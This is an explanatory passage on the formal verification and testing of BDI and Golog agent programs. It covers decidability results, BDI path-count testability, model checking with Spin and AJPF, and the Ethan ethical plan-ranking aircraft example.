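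Undecidability means that no single method can settle the question for every program, but a tool may still verify a particular one. For example, the agent on its way home has three plans and a few beliefs, so a tool could explore everything it might do. For Golog, Claßen and colleagues start from an earlier method that gives a correct answer if it stops but may run forever. While it is running, a designer has no general way to tell whether it is about to finish.

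### Restrictions on the language

Claßen and colleagues illustrate this method with a robot that collects dirty dishes from rooms and takes them to the kitchen, while people keep leaving more. To check whether a dish could stay dirty forever, the method starts with the condition "dish x is dirty in room y". It then strengthens the condition to "dirty now, and some next action leaves it dirty", and repeats this until another round makes no difference.

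It may never stop, either because the conditions keep changing forever or because the check for whether two conditions are equivalent never finishes. That check is undecidable in full first-order logic, which has "for all" and "there exists" over objects.

Claßen and colleagues prove that the method always stops if formulas use only two variables, the program picks only from a finite list of named objects, and effects are either context-free or local. Context-free effects do not depend on any fact that can change. Local effects change only facts about the objects named in the action.

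| Restriction | A designer can still write | A designer can no longer write |
|---|---|---|
| Two variables | "There is a route made of three roads" | "If x leads to y and y leads to z, then x leads to z" |
| Finite choice | "Load dish 1 or dish 2" | "Load any dish", with no limit on how many there are |
| Context-free effects | Dropping a vase breaks it if it is fragile, where fragility never changes | Painting a door works only if there is paint left |
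| Local effects | Locking a door works if the agent has the key | A bomb kills everyone near it |

Two variables are enough to describe the route because the formula can reuse x and y for the later stops. A designer who needs the rule about paint can choose local effects instead of context-free ones. But dropping any of the three restrictions makes verification undecidable again. With all three, the program contains finitely many fully named actions, such as "load dish 1 in room 2". Tracing a condition back through them produces only finitely many different conditions, so the process always ends.

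In the published example, the robot has two dishes and two rooms. According to the method, no dish can stay dirty forever if none is dirty at the start. But nothing in the program makes the robot visit both rooms, so a dirty dish left in room 2 could stay dirty forever if the robot goes to room 1 on every trip.

The answer is correct for the formula, which is about whether a dish could "always" be dirty, meaning from the start of the run onwards. A dish that becomes dirty later does not count, even if it then stays dirty forever. To cover this case, the designer would have to ask whether a dish could "eventually always" be dirty.

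Zarrieß and Claßen later showed that verification can remain decidable even when one action, such as exploding the bomb, affects an unlimited number of objects. In a theory, the objects that an action affects can depend on other facts. Moving a briefcase, for example, moves everything in it, so the fact "at" depends on the fact "in". Verification is decidable if such dependencies never form a circle. The counter machine violates this condition because the marker's new position depends on its old one. Verification is also decidable, even with circles, in what Zarrieß and Claßen call flat theories, where the formula for the affected objects contains no "for all" or "there exists". A tool can check either condition by inspecting the text of the theory.

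These results still require finite choice and two variables, although formulas can now count, as in "at most one server hosts this process". The properties also cannot have temporal operators inside a statement about all objects, so a designer cannot write "for every request, the robot eventually serves it". The designer can write "eventually no request is open", but this is false if a new request always arrives before the robot finishes the last one, even if the robot serves every request. The designer can also write the original property separately for each named request, provided there are finitely many.

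### Limits on how much is true at once

*Bounded Situation Calculus Action Theories* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and Patrizi, 2015) defines an action theory as bounded if, in every situation the agent can reach, the number of facts of each kind stays below a fixed limit. A bounded theory can still use full first-order logic, and its actions can involve any of infinitely many objects.

They use the example of a warehouse with a shipping dock and some storage locations, each with room for one item. Items arrive at the dock, a robot moves them around, and they leave from the dock. With a single shelf for storage, there are still infinitely many situations, because any of infinitely many items could be on the dock. But the theory treats all items alike, so what can happen next depends only on which places are occupied:

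| Dock | Shelf | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Empty | An item arrives |
| Occupied | Empty | The item leaves, or the robot moves it to the shelf |
| Empty | Occupied | An item arrives, or the robot moves the stored item to the dock |
| Occupied | Occupied | The item on the dock leaves |

A tool can now explore four abstract states. It will show that the warehouse can always be emptied. When both places are occupied, this takes three steps: the item on the dock leaves, the robot moves the other item to the dock, and that item leaves too. The tool will also show that an item on the shelf cannot always move in the next step, because the dock may be occupied.

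In general, the abstraction merges two situations if renaming the objects turns one into the other. Objects that the theory mentions by name, such as the dock, keep their names. The bound limits how many objects the facts in a situation can mention, so there are only finitely many patterns.

To follow a particular item, the abstraction also has to record which objects remain from one situation to the next. After an item leaves the warehouse, no fact mentions it, and a new arrival can take over its name. A designer therefore cannot write "an item that has left can come back", which De Giacomo and colleagues give as an example of a property outside their language. As a partial remedy, they suggest adding a "register", a fact that stores one chosen object. A record of every item that ever left would not work, because it would grow without limit and break the bound.

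Many systems have natural limits, such as a phone's memory for photos. For other systems, De Giacomo and colleagues describe two ways to impose a bound, and both change how the agent behaves. The designer can block any action that would exceed the limit. If the theory has no action for deleting photos, a full phone will never take another one. The designer can also make facts expire after a certain number of steps unless the agent refreshes them. A cleaning robot would then lose the fact that a room is clean, and might clean it again.

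Zarrieß and Claßen object that checking whether a theory is bounded is undecidable in general. De Giacomo and colleagues, however, use verification to check whether a theory that starts within a bound stays within it. These claims are compatible if the designer specifies the bound. To test a bound of 100, a tool can block every action that would exceed it and then verify whether any action is ever blocked. Without a specified bound, the tool must determine whether any bound exists. For a theory that simulates a Turing machine, this means determining whether the machine uses only a finite part of its tape, which is also undecidable.

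De Giacomo and colleagues prove that verifying bounded theories is EXPTIME-complete. This means that some algorithm can do it in time that grows exponentially with the size of the input, and that every algorithm needs exponential time on some inputs. The warehouse illustrates the growth, since 20 shelves and a dock give 2²¹, or about two million, patterns of occupied places even before the tool follows any individual item.

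### Programs that act on uncertain beliefs

A belief program is a Golog program for an agent with unreliable actions and sensors. Its tests refer to the probabilities that the agent assigns to facts. *On the Verification of Belief Programs* (Liu and Lakemeyer, 2022) describes a robot that moves along a line, looking for coffee at position 2. Suppose it starts at position 0 but considers positions 0 and 1 equally likely. When it tries to move one unit, it stays where it is half the time. Its sensor reports coffee with probability 0.8 at position 2 and 0.1 at position 1, but the robot assumes its sensor is perfect.

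A designer might ask how likely the robot is to be certain, within two steps, that it has reached the coffee. This happens only if the robot moves successfully to position 1 and then receives a false report from the sensor, which has probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The robot is wrong in every such case, so a designer who used this property to measure success would be counting only mistakes.

Liu and Lakemeyer prove that verifying belief programs is undecidable even when all effects are context-free. The world in their proof has finitely many states, but the probabilities in the agent's beliefs can take infinitely many values. The proof translates probabilistic automata, which are finite machines with random transitions, into belief programs. No algorithm can decide in general whether some sequence of inputs brings such an automaton to an accepting state with at least a given probability.

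Removing the sensors and making outcome probabilities independent of the state is not enough either, if actions can have local effects. Liu and Lakemeyer left open the case where both the effects and the probabilities are context-free.

They do show that verification is decidable for properties with a step limit, such as "with probability at least 0.05, the robot is certain within two steps". The designer can then no longer use properties with "eventually", such as "the robot will almost certainly find the coffee at some point", and an unlucky robot may need more steps than any fixed limit allows.

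### Deriving the agent's choices from a goal

Synthesis means computing an agent's choices from a temporal goal, rather than checking a finished program. *LTLf Synthesis on First-Order Agent Programs in Nondeterministic Environments* (Hofmann and Claßen, 2024) studies Golog programs in which the agent controls some actions and the environment controls others. The algorithm has to find a strategy that achieves the goal whatever the environment does. This synthesis problem is undecidable in general, and verification is a special case of it.

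Synthesis becomes decidable if the logic is limited to two variables, effects have no circular dependencies and choice is finite. Dropping any one of these restrictions makes it undecidable again. Hofmann and Claßen's algorithm builds a finite game whose positions record the accumulated effects and what remains of the program and the goal. It then works backwards from positions where the program may stop with the goal achieved, to find those from which the agent can force such an ending.

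The method states goals in a version of linear temporal logic for finite runs and assumes that the environment eventually stops acting. In one example, the dish robot's goal is "eventually always no dirty dishes". On a finite run, this requires only that no dish is dirty at the last instant, whereas on an endless run it would require the rooms to stay clean forever after some point. The difference matters little here, because each dish can become dirty only once. For a canteen that serves lunch every day, a designer would have to state how long a plate may stay dirty.

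Synthesis is computationally demanding even when the number of objects is limited. For goals about a fixed set of true-or-false facts, it is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the time can grow as an exponential of an exponential. Timing constraints make it harder, for instance when a robot has to switch on its camera well before it grasps something. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots*, Hofmann (2023) proves that synthesis for Golog programs with timing constraints is decidable, but reports that the method does not scale well. A second method in the same thesis scales well but relies on simplifying assumptions.

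### Resources, norms and preferences

Some simpler questions about agents are decidable but still hard. Many are NP-complete, which means a proposed solution is quick to check, but no known algorithm finds one quickly for every input. A fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would yield fast algorithms for all of them.

Fitting a goal-plan tree into limited resources is one such problem. Suppose every plan takes a fixed number of minutes and uses a fixed amount of battery charge, every action succeeds, and the agent has a limit on each resource. The question is whether some choice of plans achieves the main goal within both limits.

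An agent has four errands of sizes 3, 5, 6 and 8. For each errand, it can choose a plan that takes that many minutes and no charge, or one that takes that many units of charge and no time. If the limits are 11 minutes and 11 units of charge, the agent has to split the sizes into two groups with equal sums. It can spend time on 3 and 8, and charge on 5 and 6. If the largest errand has size 10 instead and both limits are 12, no split works. Splitting a list this way is a standard NP-complete problem, so choosing the plans is hard even before a scheduler considers the order of the steps. With only one resource, the problem is easy, because the agent can start from the bottom of the tree and choose the plan that uses the least of it for each subgoal.

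Checking compliance with norms is hard in a similar way. Deciding whether an agent can complete a program without breaking a rule is NP-complete, even when the program has no loops and each step can be checked quickly against the policy. For example, the agent might have to make many yes-or-no choices about a shipment, such as whether to insure it, and then dispatch it. If each rule forbids dispatch after a certain combination of three choices, finding choices that avoid every forbidden combination is the satisfiability problem, which is known to be NP-complete.

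Deciding whether every run complies is coNP-complete, so a violation is quick to confirm once found but may be hard to find. Exceptions alone can make the problem hard. Suppose a default rule in the policy language AOPL forbids dispatch, and a list of stronger defaults permits it for certain combinations of choices. Every run complies only if the exceptions together cover all combinations, which is hard to check even when each exception is one short line. Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Kelsen proved similar hardness results in 2015 for business processes and obligations with deadlines.

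In the preference networks called CP-nets, it is hard to check whether one outcome ranks above another. The first ranks above the second if a chain of improvements leads from the second to the first, with each step changing one variable to a preferred value. In the restaurant example, two changes are enough to get from Italian fish to French meat. In larger networks, a variable may have to change and later change back, and the chains can become very long.

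Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues proved in 2008 that this comparison is PSPACE-complete if dependencies between variables may be circular. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory but possibly a lot of time, and it includes all of NP. Without circular dependencies, the comparison is still at least as hard as any problem in NP. An efficient algorithm exists if every variable has two values and depends on at most one other variable.

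### Worst cases and ordinary programs

A complexity class describes how the required time grows over all possible inputs, and one family of difficult inputs is enough to make a problem hard. For the four errands, a tool can tabulate the lowest charge for each possible number of minutes. This takes almost no work with a limit of 11 minutes, and the same method works for a tree with thousands of goals. The method becomes impractical only if the numbers are enormous or there are many separate resources. A program with ten yes-or-no choices has at most 1,024 runs, so a tool can compare each one with the policy.

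Even a decidable problem can take too long to solve. Hofmann and Claßen's synthesis tool took 12 seconds for a warehouse robot that had to handle one box, and about 3.7 hours for two. The tool considers every order of handling the boxes, even though they need the same treatment and their order does not matter. Hofmann and Claßen suggest adding a way to recognise such symmetries, which could make the task much faster, though the general problem would stay in the same complexity class.

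## How many behaviours a test would have to cover

Designers can run an agent and see what it does even when no verification tool can handle the program. In *Model-Based Test Oracle Generation for Automated Unit Testing of Agent Systems*, Padgham, Zhang and colleagues (2013) describe testing as the most widely used approach to verification in industry and say it accounts for 30–50% of total development cost. But each test shows only one run, so testers need a rule, which software engineers call a test adequacy criterion, for deciding when they have tried enough runs. Winikoff and Cranefield counted the paths through BDI programs because they chose a strict criterion, "all paths", which requires at least one test for every path.

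### Nineteen ways to try to get a book

One of their examples is a goal with two plans, one with three actions and the other with two. Suppose the goal is to get a book and both plans are always usable:

- Shop plan: go to the shop, pay, collect the book.
- Online plan: find the book on a website, order and pay for it.

Any action can succeed or fail, and a failed action ends its plan. If the agent never tries another plan, there are seven paths. Each plan can succeed in one way, the shop plan can fail at three points, and the online plan can fail at two.

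Most BDI platforms respond to a failed plan by trying another, as the agent on its way home does. The number of paths then rises to 19, of which seven succeed and 12 fail:

| Plan tried first | Succeeds at once | Fails, then the other plan succeeds | Both plans fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 1 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Online | 1 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 × 3 = 6 |

The same rules apply to the trip home, whose plans have four steps, one step and four steps. If all three plans are usable whenever the agent has to choose, the trip has 12 paths without retries and 165 with them.

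### Why retries dominate the count

For larger programs, Winikoff and Cranefield assume a uniform goal-plan tree. Every goal has j usable plans and every plan has k subgoals, except at the bottom of the tree, where plans contain only actions. There are ℓ actions before, between and after the subgoals, and ℓ actions in each bottom plan. Let S be the number of successful paths and F the number of failed ones. For a bottom plan p, S(p) = 1 and F(p) = ℓ. For any other plan, with subgoals g,

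S(p) = S(g)ᵏ

F(p) = ℓ + (F(g) + ℓ·S(g)) · (1 + S(g) + … + S(g)ᵏ⁻¹).

The plan succeeds only if all its subgoals do, so its number of successful paths is the product of theirs. It can fail during its opening actions, during a subgoal or during the actions after a subgoal. By then, the agent may have achieved any earlier subgoals in many different ways.

Retries change only the equations for goals. Without them, the agent picks one of j plans, so S(g) = j·S(p) and F(g) = j·F(p), where p is a plan for g. With them,

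S(g) = S(p) · Σᵢ₌₁ʲ [j!/(j−i)!] · F(p)ⁱ⁻¹

F(g) = j! · F(p)ʲ.

Here i is the number of plans the agent tries, including the last one, which succeeds. The fraction j!/(j−i)! counts the orders in which the agent can try i of the j plans. The goal fails only if all j plans fail, which can happen in j! orders.

With two plans per goal, two subgoals per plan and ℓ = 1, the equations give:

| Levels of goals | Successful, no retries | Failed, no retries | Successful, with retries | Failed, with retries |
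|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 26 | 1,024 | 1,922 |
| 3 | 128 | 614 | 6,332,669,231,104 | about 1.82 × 10¹³ |

For j = 2, the equation for success with retries simplifies to S(g) = 2·S(p)·(1 + F(p)). In the three-level tree, each of the two top plans can succeed in 1,048,576 ways and fail in 3,019,651 ways. Any of one plan's failures can come before any of the other's successes, so the two counts multiply. This happens at every level, starting from the totals of the level below. Giving a goal one more plan multiplies its number of successful paths by more than F(p).

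These figures are for an agent that never tries the same plan twice for a goal. Jason's one-line recovery plan removes this limit by posting the failed goal again, which makes the number of paths infinite.

### Trees of realistic size

Winikoff and Cranefield calculated the totals for four uniform trees with ℓ = 1:

| Goals | Plans | Actions | Successful, no retries | Successful, with retries | Failed, with retries |
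|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 42 | 62 | 128 | 6.33 × 10¹² | 1.82 × 10¹³ |
| 91 | 273 | 363 | 1.59 × 10⁶ | 1.02 × 10¹⁰⁷ | 2.56 × 10¹⁰⁷ |
| 259 | 518 | 776 | 1.10 × 10¹² | 1.82 × 10¹⁵⁷ | 7.23 × 10¹⁵⁷ |
| 157 | 471 | 627 | 1.05 × 10¹⁰ | 3.13 × 10¹⁸⁴ | 7.82 × 10¹⁸⁴ |

At a million tests per second, covering every path of the smallest program would take about nine months, and covering the others would take far too long to be practical. The tree with 157 goals has more paths than the one with 259 because it has three plans per goal instead of two.

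Many of these paths contain an implausible number of failures. For the tree with 91 goals, Winikoff and Cranefield therefore counted only paths on which at most 10% of the actions fail. This limit excludes nearly all the paths, but about 8.7 × 10⁴⁷ successful ones remain.

The retries that make the agent hard to test also make it reliable. If each action in the 91-goal tree has a 5% chance of failing, the top goal fails 72% of the time without retries and 0.81% with them. A tester who runs the agent at random will therefore rarely see the top goal fail, although more than two thirds of the possible paths end in that failure. Designers could reduce the number of paths by turning retries off or keeping the tree shallow, but they would lose the robustness and flexibility that BDI programs are supposed to provide.

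The failure rate is 0.81% if actions fail independently and the agent always has another usable plan. Actions don't fail independently when, for example, a storm stops both trains and buses. If the agent has a 5% chance of finding no usable plan each time it has to choose one, the failure rate rises to 12.8%.

### Comparison with real systems and ordinary programs

To check the model, Winikoff and Cranefield built two small trees in JACK, a commercial BDI platform, and forced the program through every combination of choices and failures. JACK produced exactly the paths that the model predicted, six for one tree and 162 for the other.

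Winikoff and Cranefield also analysed the published goal-plan tree of a business-process system at the carmaker Daimler. The tree has 57 goals and is far from uniform. It has 294,912 successful paths without retries, and between 9.66 × 10¹¹ and 2.98 × 10²⁰ with them, depending on whether each plan has one action or four. They consider this an underestimate because the real plans contain further decisions. But they worked from a diagram and did not run the system, so context conditions may rule out some of the paths they counted. The system's developers tested ten scenarios and reported that finding context conditions that worked in all ten was a major challenge.

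To judge whether BDI programs have unusually many paths, Winikoff and Cranefield compared them with procedural programs made up of statements and "if" choices, without loops. Such a program with m statements has at most about 3^(m/3) paths, a maximum it reaches with a series of three-way choices. For 62 statements the maximum is about 7 × 10⁹, roughly a thousandth of the number of successful paths in the BDI program with 62 actions. Most procedural programs have far fewer paths than the maximum. For instance, programs with seven statements can have up to 12 paths but have 4.4 on average.

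This supports the claim that BDI programs are harder to test, but testing every path is a demanding criterion. A procedural program with 363 statements can have over 10⁵⁷ paths, so ordinary software can also be infeasible to test this way.

### Covering branches instead of paths

Branch coverage, or "all edges", is a weaker criterion. It requires the tests to take every branch in the program at least once, but not every combination of branches.

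In the book example, nine tests are enough to cover every outcome of each plan in both orders. If the agent tries the shop first, one test covers success. The shop plan can also fail in three ways, and the online plan that follows can end in three ways (success, failure to find the book, failure to order it). Testing every combination would take nine runs, but three can cover each failure and each ending once. If the agent tries the website first, one test covers success and four cover the two failures and the four possible endings of the shop plan. The number of tests therefore depends on the larger of the number of ways the first plan can fail and the number of ways the second can end, while the number of paths depends on their product.

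Winikoff (2016), in *How Testable are BDI Agents?*, calculated the tests needed for the same four trees. Winikoff (2017), in *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, then allowed goals to fail for lack of a usable plan, and allowed procedural programs to contain exception handlers, which are pieces of code that run when something goes wrong. The procedural columns show the most tests that a program with as many statements as the BDI program has actions could need:

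| Goals in BDI program | BDI tests (2016) | BDI tests if a goal can lack a usable plan | Procedural tests, no exception handlers | Procedural tests, 1% exception handlers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 78 | 141 | 62 | 122 |
| 91 | 2,961 | 6,391 | 363 | 1,801 |
| 259 | 808 | 1,585 | 776 | 6,940 |
| 157 | 4,767 | 10,777 | 627 | 4,362 |

A development team could run 808 tests, or even 10,777. Retries also matter much less under this criterion. According to the longer version of *How Testable are BDI Agents?*, turning them off removes almost all the paths, but cuts the number of tests from 78 to 64 in one case and from 4,767 to 642 in another. BDI programs still need more tests than procedural ones in most cases, especially with three plans per goal. The exception is the program with 259 goals, where a procedural program of the same size with exception handlers could need over four times as many.

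Each test of an agent can be laborious, however. To test an ordinary program, the tester sets the starting conditions and lets it run, but an agent keeps interacting with its surroundings. Winikoff's figures assume that the tester can control conditions throughout the run. To test the trip home, the tester might have to make the train late, then cancel the buses, then stop the rain at the right moment.

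### When history matters

Winikoff and Cranefield prefer "all paths" because what an agent has already done can affect what happens next. In the book example, the agent might pay at the shop but be unable to collect the book. If it then finds the book online and orders it, it achieves its goal but pays twice.

If a failed payment takes no money, the double payment happens on exactly one of the 19 paths, where the collection fails and the online order then succeeds. Nine tests can cover every branch and still miss that path, for example if a failed search follows the failed collection and the successful order follows a different shop failure. There are six ways to pair the three shop failures with the three online endings, and only two include the double payment.

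The opposing argument is that covering "all paths" is too strict a requirement, because many paths differ only in ways that don't matter, such as why the agent never reached the till. Winikoff notes that branch coverage is generally regarded as the minimum even for ordinary software, and accepts that the case for covering histories may be stronger for agents. The longer version of the 2016 paper calls the feasibility of testing whole BDI programs "unsettled". *Can Proof Assistants Verify Multi-Agent Systems?* (2025) still describes the view that testing is insufficient for multi-agent systems as "a well-informed assumption".

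Neither criterion distinguishes histories that matter from those that don't. A tester who knows that payment matters can choose the dangerous combination and skip most of the others. But a programmer who had thought of this would probably have written the online plan differently, and tests are most useful for finding problems that nobody has thought of. Winikoff and Cranefield suggest looking for patterns in the paths that could make agents easier to test, but they had no method for doing this in 2014.

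Another way to judge a set of tests is to introduce changes on purpose and see whether the tests detect them. Huang (2015) describes a version for agents that changes the meaning of the programming language rather than the program text. A preliminary evaluation on Jason found "some potential" for assessing tests this way.

### Values, interleaving and the right answer

Both criteria ignore the values of data. In Winikoff and Cranefield's example, a one-line program that squares a number has only one path, so a single test with any number covers it. Similarly, if a robot may start a delivery only with more than 20% battery charge, tests at 10% and 50% cover both outcomes of the condition but would not reveal that the programmer had typed 30 instead of 20. Zhang, Thangarajah and Padgham treat an agent's plans and events as the units to test, and its beliefs as the situations in which to test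 them. Even a few beliefs with numerical values can produce very many situations.

The counts also cover only one goal at a time, with its subgoals pursued in sequence. If an agent has two intentions of n steps each, it can interleave them in (2n)!/(n!·n!) ways. A run of the smallest uniform tree without failures has 13 actions, so two such runs can interleave in 10,400,600 ways. Many of these may be equivalent, but some are not. The robot that has to bring tea and recharge has four steps for one task and two for the other, which gives 15 possible orders, and only three of them both get the tea to the office and charge the robot.

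Each test also needs a standard of correct behaviour that covers more than whether the agent achieves its goal. The agent gets the book in the run with two payments, so a test that checks only for the book would pass that run. Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker (2016) developed a language for writing test conditions with temporal operators, so that a tool can detect failures automatically. The condition "the agent never pays twice" would expose the problem if a test included that run.

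Requirements are one source of conditions to check an agent's runs against. Yadav, Thangarajah and Sardina (2017), in *Agent Design Consistency Checking via Planning*, check a design before anyone programs it. They use a planner to search for one run that matches a required scenario, instead of listing every run. In their example, a bookseller must check its inventory before taking payment, but the design has no such step, so no run matches. A design passes if a single run matches, even if its other runs are wrong.

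*Testing Requirements via User and System Stories in Agent Systems* (Rodriguez, Thangarajah and colleagues, 2022) derives tests from short descriptions of what the system should do. The tests check whether the expected actions follow when a trigger occurs and its preconditions hold. They revealed unmet requirements in a simulation, already in practical use, of how civilians behave in a bushfire. The method depends on someone having described the situation, but Padgham and colleagues point out that agents are supposed to cope with conditions their developers did not consider. A tester may have no written requirement to compare the agent's behaviour with there.

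## What model checking and proof have shown about particular agents

Model checking, like testing, requires a written property, but it examines every run of a system instead of a sample. To use it, the designer has to make the system finite and describe the agent's environment as well as its program.

### From a program to a verdict

Suppose a robot has the goal of reaching a storeroom. Its only plan is to drive there, and it repeats the plan until its sensor reports that it has arrived. The designer writes a model of the environment, which specifies the possible results of each action. In this model, the wheels may slip, leaving the robot where it was, and the sensor is always right.

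A state records everything that affects what can happen next, including the agent's beliefs, its unfinished plans and its true position. The checker runs the program step by step from the initial state and follows every possibility wherever more than one thing can happen. When it comes to a state it has already reached, it links back to that state instead of exploring it again. The result is a state graph. If one attempt to drive counts as one step, the robot's graph has two states, "on the way" and "arrived", and a slip leads from the first state back to itself.

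The designer wants to know whether the robot will eventually believe that it has reached the storeroom. The checker searches the graph for a run that violates this property and finds one in which the wheels slip at every attempt. It reports that the property is false and prints the run as a counterexample. If the designer thinks this run is unrealistic and assumes at most two slips, each state must also record the number of slips so far. The graph then has four states and no endless series of slips, so the property is true.

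Now suppose the sensor can report an arrival after a slip. The graph gains a fifth state, in which the robot believes it has arrived but is still on the way. The property about the robot's belief remains true, because on every run the robot comes to believe it has arrived, even though it is sometimes mistaken. The property "eventually the robot is in the storeroom" is now false. If the designer had left false reports out of the environment model, the checker would have verified both properties.

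Checking beliefs is still useful to designers because it separates the agent's decisions from the quality of its sensors. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster describe checking the agent in an unrestricted environment first, then adding statements about the real one. Engineers might first show that the robot stops driving only after a report of arrival. If they can also show that the sensor reports an arrival only in the storeroom, then the robot never stops early.

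### Translating AgentSpeak for Spin

The first tools for verifying AgentSpeak programs used Spin, a general model checker that researchers also applied to the agent on the Deep Space 1 spacecraft. Spin takes models written in a language called Promela. *Model Checking AgentSpeak* (Bordini, Fisher and colleagues, 2003) introduced AgentSpeak(F), a restricted version of AgentSpeak, and a translation from it into Promela.

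Unrestricted agent programs can have infinitely many states, and no algorithm can verify every such program. In AgentSpeak(F), the user therefore limits how many beliefs, waiting events, active plans and messages an agent can have. If an agent exceeds its limit on active plans during the check, Spin stops with an error rather than leaving behaviour unchecked without warning.

The translation turns beliefs and events into lists, and each plan into a procedure that performs one step at a time. Spin checks every order in which several agents could run the parts of their cycles, so the result covers agents running at different speeds. But within each agent, the standard translation makes the same default choices as Jason, so a programmer who replaces the selection functions has to run the check again.

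Properties can mention beliefs, desires and intentions, which the tool looks up in the agent's data. An agent believes a statement if the statement is in its belief base. It intends something if the corresponding goal appears in one of its stacks of plans, including suspended ones. Its desires are its intentions plus any new goals it has not yet chosen a plan for. These definitions let the tool translate each property into ordinary linear temporal logic for Spin.

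### Two cleaning robots

In *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking*, Bordini, Fisher and colleagues describe two robots on a grid of 25 squares. The first robot searches for rubbish, carries each piece to the second robot, and returns to where it found the piece to continue searching. The second robot stands at an incinerator and burns whatever arrives. The environment model places two pieces of rubbish at random and lets the first robot's arm fail at most twice when picking up a piece.

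Earlier versions had faults. In one, the first robot did not skip the incinerator's square during its search, which caused inconsistent behaviour there. In another, the plan for reacting to rubbish had no context condition, so a robot already carrying one piece to the incinerator would react to a second piece if one lay on its route. The checker covered that arrangement along with all the others. The final program allows the reaction only while the robot is searching.

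Bordini and colleagues then checked six properties:

| Property | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Whenever robot 1 believes there is rubbish on its square, there will eventually be rubbish on robot 2's square | False |
| Whenever robot 1 drops rubbish at the incinerator, it will eventually want to go back | True |
| At some point robot 1 intends to take rubbish to robot 2, and it later drops some | True |
| At some point robot 1 intends to continue its search and believes that it is searching | True |
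| Whenever robot 1 wants to continue its search, it will eventually move to the next square | True |
| Whenever robot 1 moves to the next square of its search, it is not at the incinerator and believes that it is searching | True |

For the fourth property, Spin explored 333,413 states in about 66 seconds and used 210.5 megabytes of memory.

The first property had looked correct, but it fails when robot 1 delivers the last piece of rubbish and robot 2 burns it immediately. Both robots are then on the same square, and until robot 1 next updates its beliefs, it still believes there is rubbish there, although there never will be again. The robots have done their job, and the formula is wrong because it covers a belief that is out of date.

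The failed property was also the only one of the six that came close to requiring the robots to clear the grid. The third property would hold even if a robot delivered one piece and ignored the other. The remaining four describe what the robot does after a delivery or during a search, and none requires it to pick up every piece.

### Checking the program that will run

Each agent language needs its own translation into Promela, with its data structures encoded by hand. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Model checking agent programming languages*, call this work tedious and error-prone. They built a Java toolkit for writing interpreters for different BDI languages, and a model checker, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), that runs those interpreters. AJPF extends Java PathFinder, which explores the possible executions of a Java program directly. AJPF's property language adds beliefs, goals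 and intentions to temporal logic.

Gwendolen, a BDI language with plans much like AgentSpeak's, has such an interpreter. As *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* points out, AJPF checks the same Gwendolen code that the agent runs in operation. A faulty translation therefore can't make the verdict wrong, but somebody still has to write a model of the environment.

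Dennis and colleagues acknowledged that AJPF was relatively slow. The interpreter reduces the work by reporting a new state to the checker only at points in the agent's cycle that the interpreter's designer chooses. Dennis, Fisher and Webster later extended AJPF to export a program's model to Spin, to make checking more efficient, or to Prism, which calculates probabilities (*Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers*, 2013).

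Unmanned aircraft became a main application. Webster, Fisher and colleagues used Spin to check a basic aircraft controller against selected Rules of the Air, the regulations that pilots follow. They then wrote a more advanced controller in Gwendolen and checked it with AJPF against a small subset of the rules. Pilots are expected to break these rules when following them would lead to deaths, so the next question was how an agent should choose a plan when none that follows the rules works.

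### An aircraft that ranks its plans

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, extended Gwendolen for this purpose and called the result Ethan. An Ethan agent first uses its ordinary plans, which its designers assume to be ethical. If it runs out of these, it asks an external planner for new ones. The planner labels each new plan with the ethical rules it risks breaking. Each rule has a numerical rank, which is higher for rules that are worse to break.

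The agent compares two plans by the most serious rule that each would break. If these rules have the same rank, it prefers the plan that breaks fewer rules of that rank. If they also tie on that count, it compares the next rank down in the same way. The ranking depends only on whether a plan risks breaking a rule, not on how badly or how probably it would do so.

In the example that they verified, another aircraft approaches head-on. The Rules of the Air require the agent to turn right, and it does, but the intruder keeps coming. The planner then offers three plans:

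| Plan | Rules at risk, with ranks |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Turn right to avoid a collision (2) |
| Return to base | Do not collide with aircraft (4) |
| Emergency landing | The 500-feet rule (2); do not collide with objects on the ground (3); do not collide with aircraft (4) |

The agent turns left. In the published story the intruder matches this turn too, so the agent returns to base.

The environment model let the intruder appear or disappear at any moment, so that each plan could succeed or fail. Dennis and colleagues verified four properties, one for each rule. The property for the rule against colliding with objects on the ground, for example, was that whenever the selected plan breaks this rule, every untried plan breaks either this rule or the one against colliding with aircraft. AJPF explored 54 states for each property and took between 21 and 25 seconds. This is about two states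 per second, compared with about 5,000 for Spin on the cleaning robots, though one AJPF state can cover a large amount of Java computation. All four properties were true, and the paper reports no faults in the agent.

These properties are weaker than the ranking. Suppose that after the left turn fails, a faulty agent chooses the emergency landing before the return to base. The landing breaks three rules, and the return to base breaks only the most serious of them. Every property is still true, because the return to base breaks a rule that is on all of the relevant lists. But the ranking places the return to base above the landing. Dennis and colleagues say that further properties of the same kind can establish that the agent always picks the most ethical option, but they do not print them.

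### What the ranking leaves open

Even with those further properties, the proof would show only that the agent follows the ranking in its program. People outside the system decide that ranking. *Formal Raising* (2026) similarly describes this line of work as showing that an agent selects the most ethical available plan "according to a specified policy".

Another example in the Ethan paper shows that reversing the ranks can change the agent's choice. An aircraft's brakes fail on the runway, and it can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff or continue towards a manned aircraft. In the paper's text, hitting the manned aircraft has rank 4 and damaging the agent's own aircraft has rank 1, so the agent turns left. The printed program has the same four rules with their ranks reversed. Under the paper's definition, an agent with those ranks would continue towards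 the manned aircraft.

This is probably a mistake in the printed listing, since Dennis and colleagues report that the agent turns left. A model checker would catch such an error if the designer wrote the property from the ranks in the text. The property would then be false, because the agent breaks the most serious rule even though two untried plans would not. But if a tool generated the property from the ranks in the program, it would be true and the checker would miss the error.

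The planner's labels matter too. If the planner doesn't label a route as crossing a busy taxiway, the agent can choose that route and still satisfy every property. In the prototype, the researchers wrote the planner's output by hand for each example.

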